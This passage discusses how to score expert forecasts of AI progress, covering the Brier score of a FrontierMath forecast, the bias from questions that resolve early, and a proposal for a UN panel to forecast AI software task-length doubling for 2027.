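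In the FrontierMath forecast, experts gave even odds that AI would achieve a result by 2030, and AI achieved it by July 2026. The forecast's Brier score is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, which someone who knows nothing about AI could get by answering "50%" to every question. The forecast also came from outside experts, so the score doesn't measure the accuracy of either panel's members.

This early result also makes the experts look worse than they may be. If an event happens before its deadline, forecasts about it can be scored at once, but a forecast that something won't happen by 2030 can't be confirmed until 2030. For the next few years, the scored questions will mostly be those on which AI improved quickly, and people who expected slow progress will seem wrong about nearly all of them. A panel should wait for the deadline before it compares them with people who expected fast progress, or choose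 questions with deadlines only a year or so away.

The UN Panel could base such a question on the doubling trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. That length was half an hour in February 2026, and if it doubles every four to seven months, it will be between 98 minutes and four hours in February 2027. The members would need to agree on a test and a required success rate, and each would write down the probability that the result will fall below, inside or above that range. They could then publish the scores for these forecasts in their next annual report in May 2027.
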